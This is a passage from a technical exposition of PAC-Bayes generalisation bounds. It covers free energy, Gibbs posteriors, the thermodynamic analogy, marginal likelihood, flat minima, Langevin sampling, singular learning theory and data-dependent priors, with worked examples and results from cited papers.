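| Bound | Choice of β | Limit on L(G) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,160, fixed in advance | 2.90% |
| Linear | best of 97 preset values | 3.27% |
| Square-root | none needed | 3.32% |
| Catoni's formula | 10,000, fixed in advance | 0.27% |
| Binary-kl | none needed | 0.22% |

When the training loss is zero, the linear and square-root bounds are more than ten times looser than the other two. The linear bound is convenient for designing a posterior, but the binary-kl bound is better for certifying it.

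Real priors have more than two levels of loss, but the calculation carries over. In a proof by Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, one picks any threshold a and keeps only the predictors with a training loss of at most a. They contribute at least exp(−βa) times their prior mass to Z, so

−(1/β) ln Z ≤ a + (1/β) ln( 1 / P(L̂ ≤ a) ).

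The free energy is thus small if the predictors with low training loss together have enough prior mass, wherever they lie. For data like MNIST, with 10,000 training examples and a test error of 1%, Maurer estimates that predictors with a training loss below 0.001 need a total prior mass of only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

A mass this small is impossible to measure by drawing from the prior and counting. Dziugaite and Roy estimate Z by averaging exp(−βL̂) over random draws from P. In the two-level example, a thousand draws would miss all the good predictors 99.9% of the time. The estimated free energy would then be 0.5, and the bound at β = 1,160 would be 0.52 instead of 0.029. This error is safe, because underestimating Z makes the bound larger. Markov's inequality limits overestimation, since it implies that the estimate exceeds Z/δ′ with probability at most δ′.

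### The physics behind the names

Helmholtz and Gibbs introduced the free energy in the 1870s and 1880s, as Jose and Simeone recount in *Free Energy Minimization* (2020). It measures the most work a closed system can do at constant temperature. Gas molecules that all move in the same direction can drive a turbine, but the same energy spread over random motion can't be fully converted into work. Entropy measures this disorder, so the free energy is the average energy minus the temperature times the entropy.

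LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, set out a dictionary between physics and Bayesian inference. For the PAC-Bayes bound it reads:

| Statistical physics | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|
| State of the system | Predictor h |
| Energy of the state | Training loss L̂(h) |
| Density of states | Prior P |
| Temperature | 1/β |
| Entropy | −KL(Q‖P) |
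| Partition function | Z |
| Boltzmann distribution | Gibbs posterior G |
| Equilibrium free energy | −(1/β) ln Z |
| Quenched disorder, such as fixed impurities in a material | Training sample S |

As algebra, the correspondence is exact. Take M predictors with equal prior weight, and let H(Q) = −E_Q[ln Q(h)] be the entropy of Q. Then KL(Q‖P) = ln M − H(Q), and the quantity to minimise is

L̂(Q) − H(Q)/β + (ln M)/β.

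This expression is energy minus temperature times entropy, plus a constant, so it has the same minimiser as the free energy in physics. A non-uniform prior acts like a density of states in which some energy levels contain more states than others.

The temperature, however, is usually a temperature in name only. In physics the surroundings fix it, whereas a statistician chooses β to make a bound small. Authors also scale it differently. LaMont and Wiggins identify the inverse temperature with the sample size and mention a rival proposal. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, weight the total training loss instead of the average, so their parameter corresponds to β/n. These conventions can describe the same Gibbs posterior, because it depends on β and L̂ only through their product.

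In Langevin dynamics, a training method that adds Gaussian noise to each gradient step, the temperature 1/β sets the strength of the noise. For a step of size η, the noise has variance 2η/β. If the steps are small enough, the weights eventually follow the Gibbs posterior. Maurer cautions that commonly used algorithms only approximate this distribution.

It is debatable how far the analogy with thermodynamics extends beyond the formulas. *Partition function approach to non-Gaussian likelihoods* (2024) follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who argued in 1957 that thermodynamics is essentially a theory of information. It calls the distinction between sampling parameters and sampling a mechanical system artificial, and proposes counterparts of work and heat for a Bayesian update. These counterparts may help to describe sampling, but the terms that connect the free energy to the true risk, ln(1/δ)/β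 and β/(8n), arise from the random draw of the training sample, so the guarantee does not come from physics.

Without those terms, the same minimisation gives no guarantee about new data. Simeone and Romano identify it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a language model to score well on a learned measure of human preferences. The pre-trained model replaces the prior, and the negative reward replaces the training loss. The learned reward is imperfect, so the divergence keeps the adjusted model from moving too far from the pre-trained one.

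Catoni also uses "free energy" for a slightly different quantity, where the average inside the logarithm is over both samples and predictors. The free energy in the bound averages only over predictors, with the observed sample fixed.

### Log loss and the marginal likelihood

The free energy also has a meaning in Bayesian statistics if each predictor gives probabilities instead of a single answer. Let p(y|x, h) be the probability that h assigns to label y, and let the loss be the log loss, −ln p(y|x, h). Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, set β = n. The exponential of the training loss then turns into the likelihood of the labels:

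exp(−nL̂(h)) = Πᵢ p(yᵢ|xᵢ, h).

The Gibbs posterior is then the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Its normalising constant Z is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model as a whole gave to the observed labels before seeing them. The free energy is

−(1/n) ln Z = L̂(G) + KL(G‖P)/n,

the negative log marginal likelihood per example. Bayesian statisticians compare models by their marginal likelihood, and this equation shows the trade-off inside it. A more flexible model can reach a lower training loss, but its posterior may have to move further from its prior.

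Germain and colleagues illustrated this with a textbook experiment, fitting polynomials of degree one to seven to 15 noisy points from a sine curve. The KL divergence grew with every degree, but the training loss dropped sharply from degree two to degree three and only slightly after that. The marginal likelihood was highest at degree three. On 1,000 test points, the loss tended to increase for degrees above four.

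For large sample sizes n, the growth of −ln Z measures how complex a model is. In a regular model with d parameters, the data determine each parameter to within about 1/√n, so the prior mass of the parameters that fit well shrinks like n^(−d/2). This adds (d/2) ln n to −ln Z. The Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for choosing between models, uses this penalty. For the small Inception network, which has 1,649,402 parameters, the penalty would be 8.9 million nats at n = 50,000, or 178 nats per example.

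Neural networks are not regular, because many different weights compute the same function. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, use a theory by Sumio Watanabe that replaces d/2 with a number called the real log canonical threshold. Roughly, this number leaves out the directions in which the weights can move without changing the risk. For example, a model with weights a and b might make predictions that depend only on the product ab. If the best product is zero, either weight can take any value when the other is zero, and the leading penalty is (1/2) ln n instead of ln n.

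Watanabe's results describe a fixed model as n grows without limit. Wang and Yang prove bounds for finite samples, with applications to ReLU networks and low-rank matrix completion. Because the threshold depends on the true risk near its minimum, these bounds explain how fast learning can be but do not directly certify a trained network.

### Losses without an upper limit

The link to the marginal likelihood is an identity that holds for any data distribution, but a generalisation guarantee for log loss needs an assumption about that distribution. Log loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct label approaches zero, and Hoeffding's lemma requires a bounded loss.

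One can cap the log loss, as Dziugaite and Roy did in their experiments by replacing every predicted probability p with e⁻⁴ + (1 − 2e⁻⁴)p. This value lies between 0.018 and 0.982, so the loss stays between 0 and 4. For a loss in [0, B], the last term of the linear bound becomes βB²/(8n). With B = 4 and β = n, this term is 2 nats whatever the value of n. Guessing between two equally likely labels has a log loss of only 0.69 nats, so the bound is too loose to be useful for the ordinary Bayesian posterior here. With β = √n, the term vanishes as n grows, but the minimising posterior then gives the data much less weight than Bayes' rule does.

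The alternative is to assume that very large deviations are rare. A loss is sub-Gaussian with variance factor s² if, for every predictor h and every t > 0,

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ exp( t(L(h) − ℓ(h(x), y)) ) ] ≤ exp(t²s²/2).

The proof of the linear bound then works as before, with βs²/(2n) in place of β/(8n). Losses in [0,1] satisfy the condition with s = 1/2. A weaker condition, called sub-gamma, divides the exponent on the right by 1 − ct for some constant c > 0 and needs to hold only for t < 1/c. Under this condition, the last term of the bound becomes βs²/(2n(1 − cβ/n)), for β < n/c. Nobody can verify either condition from the sample alone, since both concern the unknown distribution D.

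Germain and colleagues state these conditions only on average over predictors drawn from the prior, which is too weak for their proof. Because the same h is evaluated on all n examples, the proof requires a limit on the prior average of the nth power of the left side, which can be far larger than the nth power of the average. The difference matters in their regression experiment, where the prior variance is 0.01 and the assumed noise variance is 2. At β = n, the quantity that must be limited is infinite for every n above 200, but they plot the resulting bound for up to a million examples.

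They conclude that the model with the highest marginal likelihood also has the lowest bound. This holds if all the models share the same constants s and c. In linear regression, their formula for s² grows with the number of inputs, so a larger model may need a larger s.

### Gaussian posteriors and variational inference

For a neural network, computing Z or sampling exactly from G is out of reach. The usual way out is to search a simpler family of posteriors, such as Gaussians over the weights, for the member that minimises L̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/β. By the identity at the start of this section, this quantity exceeds the free energy by exactly KL(Q‖G)/β. The search therefore finds the Gaussian with the smallest KL divergence to the Gibbs posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference. With log loss and β = n, the same identity gives

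ln Z ≥ −nL̂(Q) − KL(Q‖P),

whose right side is the evidence lower bound, the standard training objective of variational methods.

The guarantee still holds when the bound is computed with the Gaussian's own training loss and divergence, though the bound may be looser. *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors* (2015) proves that the approximation converges to the best possible prediction at the same rate as the Gibbs posterior if the divergence between the two stays small enough.

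In linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the Gibbs posterior for log loss is itself Gaussian, so restricting the family to Gaussians does not loosen the bound. In a neural network, the same restriction can loosen it a lot. In a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, reordering the units together with their weights leaves every prediction unchanged, so each solution has 600! equivalent copies. If the prior is a Gaussian centred at zero with equal variances, the Gibbs posterior G gives all the copies the same mass. A Gaussian narrow enough to cover only one of them then has a divergence from G of at least ln(600!), or about 3,242 nats. At β = 38,000, the best value in the earlier MNIST-sized example, this alone adds 0.085 to the bound. A prior centred at the network's random starting weights avoids this particular increase because it favours one ordering of the units.

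## What the free energy says about training loss and the generalisation gap

For the Gibbs posterior G, the free energy is the sum of a training loss and a penalty:

−(1/β) ln Z = L̂(G) + KL(G‖P)/β.

If we put this into the free-energy bound and subtract L̂(G) from both sides, we get a limit on the generalisation gap. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(G) − L̂(G) ≤ KL(G‖P)/β + ln(1/δ)/β + β/(8n).

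The last two terms are the same for every data set of size n, so the strength of the guarantee depends only on the divergence. In the two-level example, where the training loss was zero and the bound 2.9%, the divergence contributed 1.2 percentage points, ln(1/δ)/β contributed 0.3 and β/(8n) contributed 1.5.

The training loss at a large β is a poor indicator of the divergence, because a big network can reach almost zero loss on both true and random labels. But the training losses at all smaller values of β determine the divergence exactly.

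### Training loss as a function of temperature

Write Z_β and G_β for the partition function and the Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature β. Differentiating gives

d/dβ ( −ln Z_β ) = E_P[ L̂(h) exp(−βL̂(h)) ] / Z_β = L̂(G_β).

At β = 0 the exponential is 1 for every predictor, so Z₀ = 1 and −ln Z₀ = 0. Integrating from 0 to β then gives

−ln Z_β = ∫₀^β L̂(G_γ) dγ.

The free energy is therefore the Gibbs posterior's training loss averaged over all inverse temperatures from 0 to β. Subtracting βL̂(G_β) leaves the divergence:

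KL(G_β‖P) = ∫₀^β ( L̂(G_γ) − L̂(G_β) ) dγ.

The Gibbs posterior's training loss, plotted against inverse temperature, starts at the prior's average loss and never rises, because its slope is minus the variance of L̂ under the posterior. The posterior's KL divergence from the prior is the area between this curve and a horizontal line at the curve's end value, L̂(G_β). For a single predictor h drawn from G_β, the log density ratio is the same integral with L̂(h) in place of that end value.

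Physicists have long used this formula. In *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026) put it into the PAC-Bayes theorem and conclude that small training errors at high temperature already signal good generalisation at low temperature. They believed that work on generalisation had overlooked the formula, but found after submitting the paper that Ujváry and colleagues had used parts of it in 2023.

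In the two-level example, predictors with a total prior mass of 10⁻⁶ have zero loss and the rest have a loss of 0.5. The curve stays near 0.5 until γ is about 27.6 and then drops to zero. The area under it is 0.5 × 27.6 = 13.8 nats, as before. If the good predictors had a mass of 10⁻⁶⁰, the drop would come at 276 and the area would be 138 nats. Both posteriors end with zero training loss, but with n = 10,000 the binary-kl bound is 0.22% for the first and 1.45% for the second.

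With random labels, the drop in training loss must come at a large β. If two labels are equally likely, every predictor has a true risk of 0.5. Suppose that the training loss stays at 0.5 up to some β₀ and then falls to zero. The divergence after the drop is β₀/2. If β₀ were much smaller than 2n ln 2, or about 1.39n, the binary-kl bound would be below 0.5 and therefore false, which happens with probability at most δ. With 8,000 randomly labelled examples, the drop should therefore come no earlier than about β = 11,000.

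### Prior mass and flat minima

The area is small when enough of the prior lies on predictors with low training loss. Maurer, whose lower bound on Z appeared in the previous section, also applies it to one predictor h drawn from G. For any number r,

ln( G(h)/P(h) ) ≤ βr + ln( 1 / P( L̂ ≤ L̂(h) + r ) ).

With r = 1 the second term vanishes and the penalty is at most β, whatever the data. This limit is the same for true and random labels, and it is useless once β exceeds n. With r = 0 the limit no longer depends on β, so the penalty stays finite even at zero temperature if the predictors with the smallest training loss have positive prior mass. Maurer shows that this happens in two-class problems where some predictor separates the classes with a margin and the prior has a positive density.

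The role of prior mass gives some support to the old idea that flat minima generalise well. A minimum is flat if one can change the weights without raising the training loss much. If the low-loss region consists of several separate basins, its prior mass is the sum of theirs, and wide basins contribute most. Doubling a basin's width in each of N directions multiplies its volume by 2ᴺ. For the small Inception network, which has 1,649,402 parameters, this increases the log volume by 1.14 million nats.

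A quadratic basin makes the dependence explicit. Let the training loss be ½ Σᵢ cᵢwᵢ², where cᵢ is the curvature in direction i, and let the prior be a Gaussian with variance σ² centred on the minimum. Then

−ln Z = ½ Σᵢ ln( 1 + βσ²cᵢ ).

A direction with no curvature adds nothing. A steep direction adds about ½ ln(βσ²cᵢ), so the penalty grows with the logarithm of the curvature.

An older argument for flatness, recounted in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), is that weights at a flat minimum need fewer digits to keep the same performance, which reduces their description length. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added in 1997 that the minimum should be equally flat for each parameter.

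The best-known objection is that flatness depends on how the network is parameterised. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 1,000 and dividing the next layer's by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the minimum much sharper in some directions. Maurer replies that a change of coordinates must also transform the prior, and the transformed prior gives each basin the same mass as before. If we keep the prior and only move to the rescaled weights, the total low-loss mass still doesn't change, because it includes both the original and the rescaled weights. The objection does apply to measures of flatness that use only the curvature around one set of weights.

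### Evidence for and against flatness

*Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the evidence for a link between flat minima and better generalisation. Keskar and colleagues observed in 2017 that training with larger batches tended to give sharper minima and worse generalisation. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues compared many proposed measures of generalisation and found that those based on sharpness correlated most strongly with it.

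Newer experiments measure the size of basins directly. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) measured how far they could move from trained weights in each of 500 random directions before the training loss passed a threshold, usually 0.1, and estimated the basin's volume from these distances. They also trained networks on the same data plus some wrongly labelled images. These networks still fitted the original data, but they generalised worse and usually lay in much smaller basins. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding about 3% of mislabelled images was enough to make a noticeable difference.

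Flatness does not explain the effect of adding correctly labelled images. Fan and colleagues took networks trained on large samples and measured their basins using only the training loss on a small sample. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these basins were smaller than those of networks trained on the small sample, yet the large-sample networks had far better test accuracy. As the sample grew, almost all basins shrank, but the ones that generalised poorly shrank faster. The volume estimates are rough, since they cover only points reachable in a straight line and depend heavily on the longest distance found, but the differences were much larger than the likely errors.

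This finding is consistent with the PAC-Bayes bound, which is only an upper limit on the true risk. A network in a small basin may have a low true risk that the bound can't guarantee from a small sample. However, the finding contradicts the stronger claim that the flattest minimum is the best one.

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) gives further evidence against that claim. In its large-scale experiments, weight decay, data augmentation and even sharpness-aware minimisation, a method designed to find flat minima, often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better generalisation. The paper also constructs classification tasks in which a tighter decision boundary made the minimum sharper even though the model generalised perfectly. Sharpness therefore depends partly on the function the network has to learn.

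Extreme flatness can also prevent learning. *When Flatter Is Not Always Better* (2026), an article from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, describes how Leonardo Galli and colleagues trained networks with steps close to the largest that kept training stable. Some runs soon reached the flattest regions and stayed there, with accuracy close to random guessing. Limiting the largest steps let such runs pass through slightly sharper regions and succeed. Minimising the free energy would not favour the stuck networks, because the free energy includes the training loss as well as the penalty. It can still be high on a very flat plateau where every prediction is poor.

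### How Langevin sampling works

To compute the area for a real network, we need its average training loss under the Gibbs posterior at many temperatures. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so researchers run the Langevin dynamics described in the previous section. For a Gaussian prior with variance σ² centred at zero, one step is

w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇L̂(w_t) − ηw_t/(βσ²) + √(2η/β) ξ_t,

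where η is the step size and ξ_t is a fresh vector of standard normal noise. The term with σ² pulls the weights towards the prior's centre, more weakly at large β. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) saves time by computing the gradient on a small random batch of examples at each step.

Finite steps introduce an error, which we can calculate for the loss ½cw² if we leave out the prior term. Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηc and adds noise of variance 2η/β, so the variance of w settles at

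1 / ( βc(1 − ηc/2) ).

The Gibbs posterior has variance 1/(βc). The sampler therefore spreads too widely and overestimates the training loss.

One can also prove a guarantee without waiting for the sampler to converge. *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* does so with a version of the second law of thermodynamics: the divergence from a stationary distribution never grows over time. Let Q_t be the distribution of the weights at time t, and start from the prior, so that Q₀ = P. Then

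KL(Q_t‖G) ≤ KL(P‖G) = βL̂(P) + ln Z.

The variational identity gives KL(Q_t‖P) = KL(Q_t‖G) − βL̂(Q_t) − ln Z. When we combine the two, ln Z cancels:

KL(Q_t‖P) ≤ β( L̂(P) − L̂(Q_t) ).

The gap is then at most √( (βL̂(P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ) at any moment of training, however many parameters the network has. The result applies to continuous Langevin dynamics with a regulariser that matches the prior. On the temperature graph, the bound replaces the area under the curve with a rectangle as high as the initial loss. This rectangle is almost the same for true and random labels, so the bound becomes vacuous when β is much larger than n. The training error plus the bound was below 50% with β of order n in small experiments on a parity problem and on two-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), though the bound was not tight.

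Maurer and colleagues tighten the rectangle bound for a sampler that approaches the Gibbs posterior G. Let s be the fraction of the initial divergence KL(P‖G) that remains at time t. Their upper bound on KL(Q_t‖P) is s times the area of the rectangle plus (1 − s) times the area under the curve, so it falls towards the area under the curve as the sampler converges.

### Estimating ln Z

Averaging exp(−βL̂) over random draws from the prior, as Dziugaite and Roy did, tends to overestimate the free energy, because almost no draws fit the data. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, note that the estimate of Z is unbiased but has very high variance. Taking the logarithm introduces the bias, by Jensen's inequality.

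Drawing from another distribution q and weighting each draw by P(h)/q(h) can reduce the variance. If q were the Gibbs posterior, every weighted draw would give Z exactly, but computing the posterior's density requires Z.

The temperature integral avoids averages dominated by very rare draws. Choose inverse temperatures 0 = β₀ < β₁ < … < β_K = β, run the sampler at each one except the last, and compute

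Γ = Σₖ (βₖ − βₖ₋₁) L̂(G_{βₖ₋₁}).

Each term is the area of a rectangle whose height is the training loss at its left end. The loss curve never rises, so the rectangles cover the whole area below it and Γ ≥ −ln Z. The bound therefore remains valid when Γ replaces −ln Z. A sampler that overestimates the training loss makes Γ larger, which also keeps the bound valid.

The grid needs to be fine where the curve falls. In the two-level example, doubling the inverse temperature at each step from 1 upwards gives Γ = 17.6, while the true value is 13.8. If the first step instead goes from 0 to 500, the first rectangle alone has an area of 250.

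To turn Γ into a divergence we also need to know how far the final sampler's distribution Q is from the Gibbs posterior. By the variational identity,

KL(Q‖P) ≤ Γ − βL̂(Q) + KL(Q‖G),

provided that Γ is at least −ln Z. Leaving out KL(Q‖G) makes the estimate too small, which is unsafe, and no practical method measures this term for a large network. Random fluctuations in the estimated losses can also push Γ in either direction.

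### Experiments with true and random labels

Maurer and colleagues tested the method on two-class problems, separating digits 0–4 from 5–9 on MNIST and animals from vehicles on CIFAR-10. In the main experiments they trained with SGLD on 8,000 images at β = 0, 500 and 1,000, then doubled β up to 64,000. They repeated every run with random labels. The prior was a Gaussian with σ = 5, and δ was 0.01.

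At β = 64,000, the fully connected networks had a training error of about 10% or less on random labels. The training error curves differed at high temperature (low β). On MNIST with true labels, the error had fallen to 17% at β = 500 and 10% at β = 1,000. The error initially fell more slowly on CIFAR-10, where the networks also generalised less well.

The numerical bounds required an additional assumption. The theory would need step sizes of around 10⁻⁷ even for the smallest network, but the experiments used 0.01 and 0.005. Maurer and colleagues therefore calibrated the estimated divergence. They found the smallest factor by which they could multiply the estimate for random labels and still get a bound of at least 50% at every temperature, and then used the same factor for true labels. This assumes that the sampler distorts both estimates in the same proportion, for which they sketch an argument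 only in simplified settings such as linear regression. The results for true labels are:

| Data and network | Calibration factor | Estimated bound, β = 1,000 | Estimated bound, β = 64,000 | Test error, β = 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 1,000 | 0.77 | 17.7% | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, 3 hidden layers of 500 | 0.26 | 23.5% | 13.1% | 5.5% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 (convolutional) | 0.08 | 8.9% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
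| CIFAR-10, 2 hidden layers of 1,500 | 0.89 | 29.1% | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 hidden layers of 1,000 | 0.24 | 36.4% | 28.1% | 17.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 (convolutional) | 0.18 | 23.3% | 20.3% | 9.0% |

The estimates are above the test error in all six cases. On each data set, the estimates at β = 1,000 rank the three networks in the same order as their test errors at β = 64,000. This is good evidence that training loss at high temperature predicts generalisation, although three networks per data set is a small sample.

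The numbers are much weaker as certificates. The bound for random labels is at least 50% by construction, so it isn't independent evidence for the method. All the factors are below 1, so calibration always reduced the penalty. If LeNet-5's training error was close to zero, removing its factor of 0.08 would raise the estimate from 3.8% to about 37%. The same calculation for the MNIST network with two hidden layers raises the estimate only from 8.6% to about 11%.

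Maurer and colleagues also compared their method with certificates that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues published in 2021, on all ten MNIST classes, with priors that use no data. For a fully connected network, their estimated bound was 24.7%, and the best earlier certificate was 31.6%. For a convolutional network, the figures were 20.3% and 21.7%. Their networks needed no special training objective, but their bounds, unlike the earlier certificates, depend on the sampler being accurate, which has not been proven.

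### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory describes how fast the penalty grows with the sample. Let t be a small excess risk, meaning true risk above the smallest achievable value. Under technical conditions, the prior mass of predictors with an excess risk of at most t shrinks like

t^λ (ln(1/t))^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which the previous section introduced as the real log canonical threshold, and m is a whole number called its multiplicity. With β proportional to n, the Gibbs posterior concentrates on predictors with an excess risk of order 1/n. Setting t = 1/n and taking logarithms gives Watanabe's large-sample formula for −ln Z, after subtracting the contribution of the smallest achievable loss:

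λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a term that stays bounded.

If a model has one weight w and its excess risk is w², the weights that satisfy w² ≤ t form an interval of width proportional to t^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the excess risk is w⁴, the width is proportional to t^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. The w⁴ minimum is flatter and has the smaller coefficient. At n = 50,000 its leading penalty is 2.7 nats, compared with 5.4 for w². In the earlier example, where predictions depend only on the product ab, the excess risk is (ab)². The region where |ab| ≤ √t has an area proportional to √t ln(1/t) for small t, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

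The temperature curve contains the same information. If −ln Z grows like λ ln β, its derivative is λ/β, so at large β the training loss is about λ/β above its minimum. In a regular model with d parameters, λ = d/2, so this excess is about d/(2β).

The coefficient λ can differ between regions of the same network's weight space. The blog post *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam’s Razor* explains that, until there is enough data, the Gibbs posterior can therefore concentrate on a simpler region that fits slightly worse. Suppose one region has λ = 1/2 and no excess loss, and another has λ = 1/4 and an excess loss of 0.001. With β = n, the leading terms are ½ ln n and 0.001n + ¼ ln n, so the second region has the lower free energy up to about 1,900 examples. Ordinary gradient descent does not necessarily end up in the region with the lower free energy, and the post calls the relation between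 gradient descent and the Gibbs posterior a key open problem.

Wang and Yang prove a version for finite samples. They assume that the random variation of the excess loss shrinks along with the excess risk, which holds for squared loss with bounded predictions and sub-Gaussian noise. Let V be the constant in this condition. If β is a small enough fixed multiple of n, then with probability at least 1 − δ the Gibbs posterior's excess risk is at most

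2 / ( β(1 − Vβ/(2n)) ) × [ λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + ln(2/δ) + C ],

where C does not depend on n. Their proof uses PAC-Bayes inequalities in both directions, between training loss and true risk, to replace the random partition function by one that contains only the true risk. The geometry of the model then determines λ.

For ReLU networks, they combine this theorem with an existing result that λ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function. If that network has 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output, it has 61 parameters, so λ is at most 30.5 even if the trained network has millions of parameters. This bound assumes that a ReLU network within the model computes the true function exactly.

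The constant C can outweigh the gain from a smaller λ. In low-rank matrix completion, the task is to fill in a table from some of its entries. For a table of 10,000 users by 50 items with true rank 2, and a model that allows rank 20, Wang and Yang's formula gives λ = 10,480, about a tenth of the 100,500 that half the parameter count would give. But they bound C only to the order of the allowed rank squared times the sum of the table's dimensions, times a logarithm. Here that is about 4 million before the logarithm. With half a million observations, λ ln n is only about 138,000, so the theorem gives no useful number for a table of this size.

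### Can the marginal likelihood choose between models?

With log loss and β = n, Z is the marginal likelihood, so a model with a higher marginal likelihood has a lower free energy. Lotfi and colleagues argue that such a model need not have a lower test error. They compared 25 convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, estimating ln Z with the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian approximation around one minimum. With a narrow prior, of precision (inverse variance) 100, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to have higher test accuracy. With precisions of 0.1 and 0.001, the correlation became increasingly negative, although the prior's width had little effect on accuracy.

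This can happen because lowering the precision from 100 to 0.001 multiplies σ² by 100,000, which adds about ½ ln 100,000, or 5.8 nats, to the quadratic formula for every steep direction. A network with a million more steep directions gets an additional penalty of 5.8 million nats, even if its predictions hardly change.

Lotfi and colleagues also give a reason that doesn't depend on the approximation. The marginal likelihood is a product of predictions made in sequence:

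ln Z = Σᵢ ln p( yᵢ | xᵢ, all earlier examples ).

The first terms of the log marginal likelihood measure how well the model predicts when it has seen almost no data, and they count as much as the last ones. A model with a broad prior can predict badly at first, learn fast and end up predicting better than a model that started well. In one regression example, at every sample size from 50 to 296, the marginal likelihood was higher for the model that generalised worse.

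*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) replies that a high marginal likelihood does give a guarantee on new data, through the PAC-Bayes theorem of Germain and colleagues, and calls the debate far from concluded. The guarantee holds under the theorem's assumptions, but it doesn't determine which of two models is better, because the model with the lower bound can have the higher true error. For example, one model may have a bound of 20% and a true error of 10%, while another has a bound of 30% and a true error of 5%.

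A stronger reply is that the negative correlations come partly from the prior and the approximation. The correlation became positive when Lotfi and colleagues tuned the prior's precision separately for each layer, but it stayed negative among the plain convolutional networks when all layers shared one precision. The Laplace approximation also covers only one basin, so it misses most of the mass that a broad prior gives to equally good solutions elsewhere.

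Tuning the prior can give a high marginal likelihood but poor predictions, as happens if we centre a narrow prior on weights that overfit the sample. The PAC-Bayes theorem excludes such a prior because the prior depends on the training data.

Lotfi and colleagues propose dropping the early terms of the sum and keeping only the predictions for later examples. This conditional marginal likelihood is the marginal likelihood of the later examples under a prior learned from the earlier ones. It correlated positively with test accuracy for both narrow and broad priors, though the largest convolutional networks were outliers because they were overconfident.

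## When a prior may depend on the data: the exact condition, and priors built from the data distribution

Suppose a network has memorised 50,000 randomly labelled images, and Q adds so little noise to its weights that it still makes no training errors. If we then use Q itself as the prior, the KL divergence is zero. With δ = 0.05, the binary-kl formula would bound the error rate at 0.02% and the square-root formula at 1.0%, although the true rate with ten classes is 90%.

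Some versions of the mistake are harder to notice. For example, moving the centre of a Gaussian prior only halfway from the starting weights to the trained weights divides the KL divergence by four. The resulting number may look reasonable, but the theorem does not justify it.

The proof of the linear bound uses the prior's independence from the sample only to exchange the two averages. If we skip the exchange and keep the quantity it would have bounded, we get a theorem that holds for any prior.

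### The general condition

Let P_S be a rule that assigns a distribution over predictors to every possible sample S. The rule must be in place beforehand, but its output may depend on S in any way. Let F(h, S) be any function of a predictor and a sample, and define the exponential moment

ξ = E_S E_{h∼P_S}[ exp(F(h, S)) ].

If ξ is finite, then with probability at least 1 − δ every posterior Q satisfies

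E_{h∼Q}[F(h, S)] ≤ KL(Q‖P_S) + ln ξ + ln(1/δ).

Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, proved this for a posterior that comes from one fixed rule. Maurer (2024), in *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms*, gives a short proof that covers all posteriors at once:

1. For any one sample, P_S is an ordinary distribution, so the change-of-measure inequality applies: E_Q[F] ≤ KL(Q‖P_S) + ln E_{h∼P_S}[exp(F)] for every Q.
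2. The average inside the logarithm is a non-negative number that depends only on S, and its mean over samples is ξ. By Markov's inequality it is at most ξ/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.

Choosing F = β(L − L̂) turns the theorem into a bound on the true risk:

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + ( KL(Q‖P_S) + ln(1/δ) + ln ξ ) / β.

For a fixed prior, exchanging the averages and applying Hoeffding's lemma gives ln ξ ≤ β²/(8n), which recovers the linear bound. As Rivasplata and colleagues point out, the usual assumptions of a fixed prior, a bounded loss and independent examples are used only to control ξ.

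In the memorising case, suppose that there are two equally likely labels, assigned at random. Every predictor then has a true risk of 0.5. Let P_S put all its weight on a network that fits S perfectly. For every sample F equals β(0.5 − 0), so ln ξ = β/2. Dividing by β adds exactly 0.5 to the bound, which becomes

L(Q) ≤ 0 + 0.5 + ln(1/δ)/β.

The KL divergence is still zero, but the moment term restores the missing error.

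Many priors depend on the data much less than this. Suppose we fix M priors before seeing the sample and pick one afterwards. The chosen prior's average of exp(F) is at most the sum of all M averages, so ln ξ ≤ ln M + β²/(8n). Picking from a thousand priors therefore adds at most 6.9 nats. Dziugaite and Roy chose the width of their Gaussian prior this way in 2017.

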